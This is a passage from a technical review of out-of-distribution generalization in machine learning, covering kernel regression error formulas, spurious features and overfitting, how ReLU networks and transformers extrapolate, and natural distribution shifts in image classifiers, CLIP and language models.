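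A more general formula covers kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity of a new input to each training input. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived its average OOD error with a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous but matched their simulations closely. The kernel splits every function into components, and from n examples the method learns some share aᵢ of component i. Their result can be rearranged as

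OOD error = U′ + (σ² + U) × G′/(1 − G)

U is the mean square of the unlearned part of the true function on the training inputs, and U′ is the same quantity on the new inputs. G is Σaᵢ²/n. G′ is the same sum with each term multiplied by the ratio of that component's mean square on the new inputs to its mean square on the training inputs. In the worked example, the learned shares are 99% of the strong direction and 1% of each weak one, and the formula gives 0.02 before the shift and 1.01 after it.

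By this formula, a shift raises the error when it gives more weight to components the model has not learned, or to components in which it has stored noise, and lowers the error when it gives them less weight. Canatar and colleagues took 1,000 handwritten eights and nines and searched for test distributions that would make the error as low or as high as possible, changing only how often each image appeared. The errors of networks with 2,000 units per hidden layer closely matched the predictions in both directions. No test image was of a new kind, so the difference in error came from which familiar images became common, not from distance from the training data.

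### Spurious backgrounds

In these examples the model had learned the right function and added noise to it. A perfect fit can also favor the wrong function. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied this on two image collections with a spurious feature, which goes with the right answer in training but not in general. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. Sagawa and colleagues measured the average error and the worst-group error, which is the error on the combination of label and spurious feature that the model handles worst.

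Each group had equal total weight in training, and the models varied in size. On CelebA, the narrowest network could not fit every training example and had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit them all had worst-group errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models that fitted every training example had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. Average error, by contrast, fell as model size increased.

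Model size had this effect only in combination with the reweighting. With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, even though the largest models had average errors under 5%. When Sagawa and colleagues instead discarded examples until all groups were the same size, bigger models had lower average and worst-group errors. On CelebA, this left 3.4% of the data, and a large network trained on it had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%.

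Their explanation is that large models tend toward solutions that require memorizing fewer examples. One of their simulations has 3,000 examples, each with clean spurious features and noisy core features, which determine the label. The spurious features point to the wrong label in 10% of the examples, so a model that relies on them has to memorize those 300. The core features are so noisy that even the best linear rule based on them gets about 16% of the examples wrong, which leaves about 480 to memorize. By this rough count, a large model should use the spurious features, and in the simulation it did, with a worst-group error of around 55%. If the groups are balanced, relying on the spurious features means memorizing 1,500 examples, more than the core features require. In that case, large models had lower worst-group error than small ones.

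Anyone can make such a count before running the test. For a linear version of the problem, Sagawa and colleagues proved that memorizing more examples takes larger coefficients, so the minimum-norm solution avoids it. They also showed that reweighting stops working once a linear classifier can separate all the examples, because training without a penalty then leads to the same boundary whatever weight each example has.

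The failing groups were all present in training, which matters for the distance prediction. Waterbirds on land were rare in the training set, but the large models had fitted every such example correctly and still failed on new pictures of the same kind.

### When a perfect fit rules out the right rule

Sagawa and colleagues analyzed particular training methods, so their results don't rule out a better method that fits every training example and still ignores the background. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that no method can do this in some settings. Their data come from two environments, such as two hospitals. An input with label y = ±1 is y(c + θs) plus noise, where c is a core signal, s is a spurious signal, and θ is the spurious signal's strength in that environment. A robust classifier has to work for every θ between −1 and 1, so it must largely ignore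 s. This goes beyond covariate shift, because the most likely label for a given input can change with θ.

The theorem states that there are settings in which three things hold, each with at least 99% probability:

- a two-stage method finds a classifier with an error as low as one likes for every θ
- a simple average of the examples, each multiplied by its label, fits all the training data
- any classifier learned from the data that fits all of it, by even a small margin, has an error of at least 50% for some θ

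The reason is clearest when θ is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. In very high dimensions, a learned classifier is in effect a weighted sum of the training examples, and since these are nearly perpendicular, it can fit an example only by giving it positive weight. Every example from the first environment contains s, so fitting them all makes the classifier depend on s. Using only the second environment would avoid this but leave examples from the first unfitted. A classifier based purely on c would fit everything, but the data don't contain enough information to distinguish it from the other perfect fits.

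Wald and colleagues simulated this case with 800 examples from the first environment and 100 from the second. Five published methods for removing spurious features helped in low dimensions. As the dimension grew, they all began to fit the training data perfectly and lost their advantage over ordinary training. The two-stage method kept working. It trains one classifier per environment, then uses held-out examples only to choose how to mix the two, so its final step sets just two numbers and cannot memorize those examples. On Waterbirds, a similar method reduced the gap in missed detections between backgrounds by about 20% at every model size, while a penalty added to ordinary training stopped working once the model fitted all the training data.

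The theorem shows that a perfect fit can be harmless on the training distribution yet incompatible with good performance on other distributions. It covers only linear classifiers in settings that Wald and colleagues chose for the proof, and it does not imply that every perfect fit relies on a spurious feature.

### How far the linear theory reaches

Bartlett and colleagues were cautious about applying their theorem to deep networks. A very wide network, suitably initialized, behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters, and the relevant variances can fall off slowly, as benign overfitting requires. But the proof assumes that each input is a linear mixture of independent components, which is false for such a network. The distribution of the data matters even for linear models. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that when the chosen fit minimizes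 the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead of their squares, overfitting can be benign for normally distributed data and not for other data, or the reverse.

Experiments on ordinary networks support part of this account. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. All three eventually fit the clean and mislabeled images about equally well, but only the largest network's test loss rose and then fell again. In that network's later layers, mislabeled images produced activity increasingly unlike that of correctly labeled images of the same class, and new images it classified correctly produced activity resembling that of the correctly labeled ones. This is similar to storing noise in directions that new inputs rarely use. However, the middle-sized network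 separated the two kinds of image about as well, and its test loss did not fall a second time, so separation alone isn't enough to cause that fall. Kubo and colleagues did not test the networks on shifted data.

Overfitting can also be malign without a distribution shift. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) studies image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. Training pairs each image with many different samples of noise, which the network learns to predict. Urfin and colleagues trained networks with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on small grayscale portraits from CelebA. The test loss fell, rose to a peak and fell again, but leveled off well above its earlier minimum, even though one might expect large networks to overfit benignly on a regression problem like this.

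They traced the cause with a two-layer model whose first layer is random. Past the peak, the variance fell, as it does in ordinary regression, but the bias kept growing. The function that best removes noise from the training images alone pulls each noisy image toward the training images it most resembles. Larger networks come closer to this function, which reproduces the training set instead of producing new faces. Overfitting in the two-layer model was benign with one noise sample per image but malign with two, and common diffusion models use about 2,000. With early stopping, the test loss instead fell steadily as the networks grew, although a separate measure of image quality still showed a peak.

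The smoothness that makes large models safe in regression therefore doesn't protect them when the training objective itself leads to the wrong function. Urfin and colleagues used one dataset and networks much smaller than current image generators, so the size of the effect at full scale is unknown.

The linear results apply best to models that keep a fixed representation and fit only a final linear layer, which is how Sagawa and colleagues built their Waterbirds models. For such a model, one can measure the variance in each direction before deployment and estimate how much error a given shift would add. In a network that learns its own representation, training changes which directions are strong and which are weak, and none of these theorems predicts the outcome. Many large language models are not overparameterized in their original training, so the theory applies more directly to fine-tuning,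 in which a finished model is trained further on a small set of examples. As Tang and colleagues point out, parameters far outnumber examples in fine-tuning.

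## Simple networks far outside their training range

The default-shape prediction is that a network's output far from its training data follows the form of the fitted function. Testing this requires inputs that are clearly far from the data, but researchers disagree about which photographs meet that condition.

### Which inputs count as outside

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines extrapolation as predicting on an input outside the convex hull of the training data. It argues that with more than about 100 dimensions, practically every new input meets this definition, even one from the training distribution.

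Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions. Nearly all the ball's volume is close to its surface, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives this as a reason that generalizing in high dimensions requires extrapolation. Here 99.4% of the volume is more than 0.95 from the center, so a new input almost certainly is too. The distances that the training inputs extend in the direction of the new one average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the new input is more than nine standard deviations out. If no training input reaches that far, no weighted average of them can either, and the new input is outside their convex hull. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, as the number of dimensions d grows, the chance of a new input landing inside the hull goes to zero for any training set smaller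 than 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion examples at d = 100.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. A ResNet18 trained on ImageNet represents each picture as 512 numbers. When the team used 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Since networks classify images outside the hull well, the team concluded that being outside it is a poor guide to whether a prediction will be right.

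Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that they had drawn the hull in the wrong space. Points partway along a semicircle are between its two ends if you follow the arc, but none of them is on the straight line joining the ends. The activity in a network's last hidden layer may also lie on a curved surface with only a few dimensions. To find those dimensions, Bonnasse-Gahot trained autoencoders on 128-unit layers of small image classifiers. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in those coordinates the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull.

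However, compression itself can move points into the hull. Every corner of a cube lies outside the hull of the other corners. When Balestriero and colleagues used eight common methods to draw high-dimensional cubes in two dimensions, this was no longer true. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* reports that, without such compression, test images fall well outside the training set's hull even in a 64-dimensional last hidden layer.

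The dispute matters less because Bonnasse-Gahot also found that distance to the nearest training image predicted errors better than hull membership did. This comparison used 16 compressed coordinates, with about half the test images inside the hull. The result supports the distance prediction, at least for test images from the training distribution. The exception was a set of networks that classified CIFAR-10 poorly, for which some distance measures did not show the pattern.

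The default-shape prediction is easier to test on functions of a few numbers, because an experimenter can move an input as far from the training data as they like.

### Straight lines beyond the data

*On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) gives a recent version of the prediction, which is that a network's output is often arbitrary, linear or divergent outside the training domain. This rules out almost nothing, but an exact prediction is possible for networks built from the most common kind of hidden unit.

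That unit is the ReLU, which computes max(0, w·x + b), where w and b are parameters. If the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction v, so that x = tv with t growing, then w·x + b equals (w·v)t + b, a straight line in t that crosses zero at most once. After the last of these crossings, each unit either stays at zero or is linear in t, so the output of a network with one hidden layer is exactly a straight line. Deeper ReLU networks also end in a straight line, because they have a finite number of linear pieces and a ray that leaves a piece never returns to it.

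This argument doesn't rule out many more bends before the line begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed how quickly it takes over. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer that are infinitely wide, start from random parameters and learn in infinitesimal steps. For any h > 0, the slope

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h

approaches a constant that depends on the direction v, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Xu and colleagues also trained finite networks of various depths and widths. When they fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, the lines always explained more than 99% of the variation.

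Suppose such a network has fitted y = x² closely between −1 and 1, and continues with the slope it has at the right-hand edge, about 2. Its output beyond the edge is then 2x − 1. At x = 1.1 it gives 1.20 instead of 1.21, at x = 2 it gives 3 instead of 4, and at x = 10 it gives 19 instead of 100. Training could leave a somewhat different slope, but x² eventually grows faster than any straight line. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions across many training settings.

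### When extrapolation succeeds

A ReLU network can extrapolate correctly if the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealized network then converges to the true function everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided that the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. With carefully chosen inputs, 2d examples are enough for d input variables, with one on each side of the origin along each of d perpendicular axes. Ordinary linear regression through the origin needs only d examples, but a ReLU network can bend at the origin, so it needs examples on both sides. When Xu and colleagues held one input variable constant in training, or kept some variables negative, the errors outside the training range were much larger.

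Engineers can also build the nonlinear part of a problem into the network. To find shortest paths on a map, a program repeatedly adds the length of each road to the distance already found and keeps the smallest total. If the network's design includes the "keep the smallest" step, the network only has to learn the addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues built steps like this into networks that operate on graphs, which then predicted well on graphs with sizes, structures and edge lengths absent from training.

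Other hidden units lead to other default shapes. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated well when the unit resembled the target. Networks of tanh units, for example, extrapolated a tanh function but not others. For networks with one hidden layer, one can work out the default shape from the unit's formula:

| Hidden unit | Output far from the data | Kind of function it can follow there |
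|---|---|---|
| ReLU, max(0, z) | Straight line | Linear |
| tanh z | Constant | Leveling off |
| cos z | Bounded oscillation | Periodic |
| z² | Parabola | Quadratic |
| Gaussian bump centered on a training point | Constant | Leveling off |

A network of squared units is itself a quadratic polynomial, so three exact examples of y = x² would fix its output everywhere.

Even without a matching unit, a network can follow a smooth enough function for some distance. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, studied functions that stay smooth when their inputs take complex values. The training inputs range from −1 to 1 in every variable, and the test inputs can be anywhere from −ω to ω. Without noise, and ignoring logarithms, the worst error with m examples falls as m^(1−1/p), for a p between 0 and 1 that satisfies

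(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) × B < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

B is the sum of the function's roughness in each variable, and ε is a fixed allowance. The roughness must also fall off quickly enough from one variable to the next. For the error to fall as 1/m, p must be 1/2. B must then be below ε/2.8 to extend the range by 10%, and below ε/51 to double it. The bump in the earlier polynomial example is not smooth enough, because its formula divides by zero at the imaginary inputs ±0.2i.

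The theorem applies to tanh networks that Adcock and colleagues designed to imitate polynomials. They also trained an ordinary fully connected network on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. Its error outside the training range kept falling as they added data, though more slowly than its error inside the range. So for functions this smooth, data from inside the range constrains the network's output outside it.

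### Overconfidence and the best constant guess

Straight-line extrapolation makes a classifier overconfident. The network computes a score fₖ for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities, exp(fₖ) / Σ exp(fᵣ). When an input is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, the scores eventually become straight lines in α, and the lead of the score with the largest slope grows without limit. With two classes, a lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%, a lead of 5 gives 99.3%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost every input the top probability tends to 100% as α grows, unless two classes' scores have identical slopes.

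They then took images of random noise and looked for the smallest α at which a trained classifier was 99.9% confident. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Training the networks to give low confidence on noise raised the MNIST median to 3 × 10¹⁵, but a network trained on CIFAR-100 stayed at 9.9.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found what looks like the opposite. Across eight image and text datasets, they measured how unusual new inputs were by how easily a small separate model could tell them from the training data. The more unusual the inputs, the closer the predictions came to the best constant guess, which is the single answer that would minimize training error if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, that guess gives each class a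 probability equal to its frequency in the training data, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the networks' later layers. Familiar inputs produce activity in the few directions that a layer's weights amplify. Unfamiliar inputs produce activity partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants that each layer adds dominate the output. When they set the activity in a late layer to zero, the constants alone gave an output close to the best constant guess.

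Engineers can use this drift. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer on CIFAR-10: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best constant prediction of the reward for choosing any class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining. As they added noise to the test images, the network's predicted rewards for choosing a class moved toward −3.5, and it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained in the same task.

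The two results are compatible because they concern different ways of moving away from the data. Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues tested images and text of normal size, and their theory limits the length of the input to 1. That theory mostly uses ReLU networks without added constants, in which multiplying the input by α multiplies every score by α. Suppose such a network has two classes and scores one of them 6 points higher than the other on a familiar image, for a confidence of 99.8%. On an unfamiliar image of the same size, the lead might shrink to 0.6, for a confidence of 65%. Multiplying the unfamiliar image's pixel values by ten would restore the 6-point lead and the 99.8% confidence.

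Hein and colleagues found that the drift can be far from complete on images of normal size. Their CIFAR-10 classifier, which recognizes animals and vehicles, had an average top probability of 94.9% on its own test images, 80.0% on house numbers, 73.8% on classrooms and 82.5% on noise. The last three averages were closer to the best constant guess of 10% but still far above it, even though none of the classifier's possible answers could be right. They also searched for small changes to the noise images and found some altered images with a top probability of 100%. Kang and colleagues list inputs designed to fool a network as an exception to the drift, and they can't yet say in general when it will occur or how far it will go.

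### Transformers that learn from examples in the prompt

Most language models are transformers, a design in which each position in the input draws information from other positions through weighted averages called attention. A transformer can learn a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. One popular explanation is that the network runs a learning procedure, such as linear regression, on those examples. If so, it should still work when the numbers in the examples are larger than those in its training data.

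In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) tested small transformers trained from scratch. Each prompt gave inputs and outputs of a polynomial, then a new input whose output the model had to predict. In training, the inputs and coefficients lay between −1 and 1. The data had no noise, so ordinary least squares could recover the polynomial exactly at any scale. On straight lines, the transformer's mean squared error was 0.000009 at the training scale, 0.62 when the coefficients could be three times as large, and 27 when they could be ten times as large. Training on a range of −5 to 5 delayed the failure, but the error still rose from 0.03 at a scale of 5 to 1.61 at a scale of 10.

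Naim and colleagues also used a harder task, predicting the outputs of random ReLU networks with ten input variables. They divided the mean squared error by the mean squared output, so always guessing zero would score 1. The transformer scored 0.23 at the training scale and 0.77 when the range of the inputs tripled. The ReLU networks had no bias terms, so tripling their inputs triples their outputs. Scaling the prompt down to the training range and the transformer's prediction back up would therefore have kept the score at 0.23.

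As Naim and colleagues moved the new input farther out and kept the examples fixed, the transformer's predictions also leveled off, at finite values that depended on the direction. Part of the reason is final normalization, a standard last step in which the network rescales its activity to a limited size before it computes the output. Naim and colleagues proved that this keeps the output below a fixed bound for every input, so the network cannot indefinitely follow any polynomial except a constant.

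The bound doesn't explain the whole failure. A transformer trained without final normalization did equally well at the training scale but had an error of 36 on lines with coefficients up to ten times as large. Naim and colleagues suspected attention because, on distant inputs, the first layer concentrated its attention on the equivalent of about two positions in the prompt. But spreading the attention more evenly did not fix the problem, even when they trained new models that way. The leveling off follows from the architecture, but the loss of accuracy well before that point still lacks a full explanation. These were also small models trained only on this kind of task.

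### Language models and named functions

Large language models can extrapolate better when the prompt names the kind of function. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (May 2026) gave a model two points between −5 and 5 and told it whether they came from a straight line or a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve that falls to zero on both sides. They then asked for the value at inputs from 10 to 10,000, one at a time and without written reasoning. The model's answers were correctly close to zero for the Gaussians and broadly continued the trend for the lines, so no single default shape fits both results. The test covered only three functions of each kind.

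The bound from final normalization does not apply here in the same way. It limits the scores that a language model assigns to possible next pieces of text, but the model writes a number in several pieces and can express a larger number by writing more digits. An input of 10,000 is 2,000 times the edge of the range that held the two examples, but as text it is an ordinary string, probably common in the training data.

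Much of the inductive bias came from the prompt. In their main experiments, which stayed between −5 and 5, Lei and Cooper found that naming the correct function family brought predictions closer to the true function, and naming a wrong one moved them further away. When the prompt named no family, the predictions often formed straight lines or curves that steadily rose or fell, which suggests that these models have default shapes too. But nobody has derived those shapes from the architecture, and rewording the prompt can override them.

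The prediction that networks fall back on a default shape mostly holds for small networks. Far from the training data, their outputs took forms that depended on the architecture. These outputs matched the true function only when it had a similar form, or for a limited distance when it was very smooth. But treating a network as a fitted curve is not enough to predict whether its output will be a straight line, a constant or an oscillation. That also requires knowing the architecture and how the new inputs differ from the training inputs.

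## Image classifiers and language models on new test sets

Networks in everyday use are more likely to receive photographs from a different camera or text from a different website than inputs ten times larger than anything in their training data. Researchers call such changes of source natural distribution shifts, and most of the practical evidence on the distance prediction comes from them.

### A second test set for ImageNet

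Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with no distribution shift. They repeated the procedures behind the original test sets, using the same image sources and labeling instructions. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, then tested classifiers from the previous decade on them.

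All the models were less accurate on the new test sets, by about 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, while sampling error was only about one point. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder, rather than because years of tuning against the same test images had inflated the original scores. If tuning were the cause, newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the original test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The researchers also recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly when they used only the easiest of their candidate photographs.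 The drop is therefore weak evidence for the distance prediction, since harder images need not be farther from the training data.

### Accuracy on a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the comparison to larger shifts and more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on new data from the training distribution against its accuracy on shifted data. In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a line. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for:

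| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | The test set by Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, after earlier training on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
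| Wildlife cameras only | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The relationship between old and new accuracy is linear only on transformed axes. In raw percentages, Recht and colleagues' line for CIFAR-10 is new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7, which gives −5% for a model that scores 40% on the old test set. Miller and colleagues therefore replaced each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. The new scale has no upper or lower limit, so any point on the line converts back to an accuracy between 0% and 100%.

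They also gave a simple model in which such a line appears. Suppose the inputs of two equally common classes are normally distributed around the points μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ is then right with probability Φ(θ·μ / σ|θ|). Let the shift multiply μ by α and σ by γ, and also move the two centers apart or together along a random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ and has little effect on the classifier. This leaves

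Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

If α/γ is 0.7, for example, a classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, from 95% to 88%, or from 99% to 95%. The argument fails if someone chooses the direction of the shift after seeing the classifier.

The curve-fitting view predicts that accuracy will drop, but it does not imply that models' accuracies on the old and new test sets will fall on a line. In the earlier regression examples, models with equal test errors had very different errors after a shift. Standard theory only limits the change in accuracy to some distance between the two distributions. If that distance were 0.12, a model with 80% accuracy could score anywhere from 68% to 92% on the new data. The line narrows this range to almost a single value.

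Miller and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10, the same line fits convolutional networks, random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers, including networks trained on as little as 1% of the data. A nearest-neighbor classifier only looks up the labels of the most similar training images, so it is about as local as a curve fitter can be. On these shifts, deep networks did about as well as the trend from such simple methods would predict. This gives some support to the comparison with curve fitting, although nobody derived the result from that view in advance.

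*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) offers an explanation based on how similar the models are. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would both be right on 64% of images if their errors were independent. Real models agree more often than their accuracies alone imply, and Mania and Sra show that a linear trend must then follow unless the shift is large. If the explanation is right, the trend comes from something the models have in common that we couldn't infer just from knowing that they fit curves.

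### When the line breaks or reverses

In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals used to test tumor detection, Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between models' accuracy at the training hospitals and their accuracy at a new hospital. Among models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

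Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. When the noise varied in the same directions as the images, R² rose to 0.93. Ordinary noise also adds variation in directions where the training images barely vary, much like the shift in the regression with 10,000 weak directions.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where the trend reverses. They retrained only the last layer of each of ten networks already trained on Camelyon17, for one to ten passes through the data. Versions of the same network that were more accurate at the training hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one. The differences at the training hospitals were small, but the pattern became obvious when they trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. They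 also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

Teney and colleagues attribute the reversal to spurious features. They explain that earlier studies missed it because researchers usually train every model for a fixed time or keep the version that scores best on the original distribution, and so discard the versions that do better on shifted data. When they pooled their ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the inverse trend was no longer visible.

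Label noise can also reverse the trend. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a spurious feature. When they corrupted each label with probability 0.5 and the networks fitted every label, higher accuracy on the training distribution went with lower accuracy on the shifted data. The relationship was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when the networks did not fit all the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early.

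In a linear simulation with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on the original distribution but lowered it on the shifted one. The larger sets contained more noise to fit, and, as in the regression with weak directions, the fitted noise did little harm until the distribution shifted.

### Accuracy above the line

Because better models usually do better on shifted data too, a high score there does not show that a training method makes models more robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore introduced effective robustness:

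effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the line predicts

For a model that scores 75% on ImageNet, Recht and colleagues' linear fit predicts 63% on their new test set. If the model scores 69% there, its effective robustness is six points, the difference between its actual and predicted scores. Most methods that were supposed to make classifiers robust gave little or no effective robustness on natural distribution shifts. Training on more diverse data was the only method that helped on several of them.

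CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first striking exception to the ImageNet line. OpenAI trained it to match 400 million images from the web with their captions, and it can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. The paper that introduced it, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), reports that CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted images by up to 75%.

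In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their diversity, text in training, text at test time, and the training objective. To separate the effect of text from that of images, they found the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. CLIP models trained on these photographs and captions stayed roughly on the line for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They concluded that the diversity of CLIP's training images was the main cause and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing.

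Effective robustness also depends on which test set is treated as in-distribution. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a set of captioned Flickr images. The YFCC models looked more robust when the baseline was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was accuracy on held-out YFCC images. Most of the difference disappeared when Shi and colleagues used both scores together to predict accuracy on the shifted test sets. Part of CLIP's apparent advantage therefore came from treating ImageNet as in-distribution for models trained on other data.

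### Removing the similar images

CLIP may have done well on sketches because the web is full of them, which would fit the curve-fitting view. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They measured the similarity between images with an existing CLIP model's representations. A new CLIP model classified 35% of test sketches correctly when the most similar training image was not very close (a similarity of 0.38), and up to 69% when the training data held a near-duplicate. This supports the prediction that accuracy falls with distance from the training data, using a measure of distance that did not depend on accuracy.

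They then removed the 8.3 million training images that were more similar to a test sketch than anything in ImageNet was, and retrained CLIP. If the score depended on the nearest training image, the new model should have scored about as low as an ImageNet classifier, roughly 14% based on the line. It scored 44.8%, compared with 50.2% before the removal.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers changed the picture. The first experiment had removed sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, but had left in millions of drawings of other things. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They used it to assemble 57 million images that were almost all natural. The table gives the accuracy of CLIP models trained on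 three sets of the same size, on test sets from which they had also removed images of the wrong kind:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions, such as sketches, when its training data contained none, and the relative loss stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images. So CLIP needed sketches in its training data, though not ones much like the test sketches. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that CLIP did better on an unseen style after training on several other styles than after training on natural images alone.

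### Loss on new text

Language models show a similar regularity, most clearly in their loss, the measure of error used in training. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six datasets and found that the loss on other text follows

L_new ≈ K × (L_train − E)^κ + E′

E is the lowest loss possible on the training distribution, and E′ is the loss that a perfect model of that distribution would still have on the new text. K and κ are fitted constants. The fitted equation also held for models trained with 20 times as much computing as any used in the fits. For models trained on web text with little code, κ was above 1 on programming code, so equal improvements on web text brought smaller and smaller improvements on code. E′ could also be well above the loss of a model trained directly on the new kind of text, and more training on very different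 text can't close that gap.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 saved models to study what determines these curves. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the model's size or the training program's settings had little or no effect, and even replacing a transformer with Mamba, which does not use attention, moved it only slightly. On these moderate shifts, architecture hardly mattered once two models had the same training data and the same loss, whereas it largely determined the output of small networks far outside their training range.

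The regularity is weaker for task scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined published results and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

### Whether one success predicts another

If robustness were a single property, a model that did better than expected on one unfamiliar test should also do so on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, checked this on a task where a model judges whether one sentence implies another. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on up to 128 examples from one dataset, and tested them on seven other datasets at many points during training.

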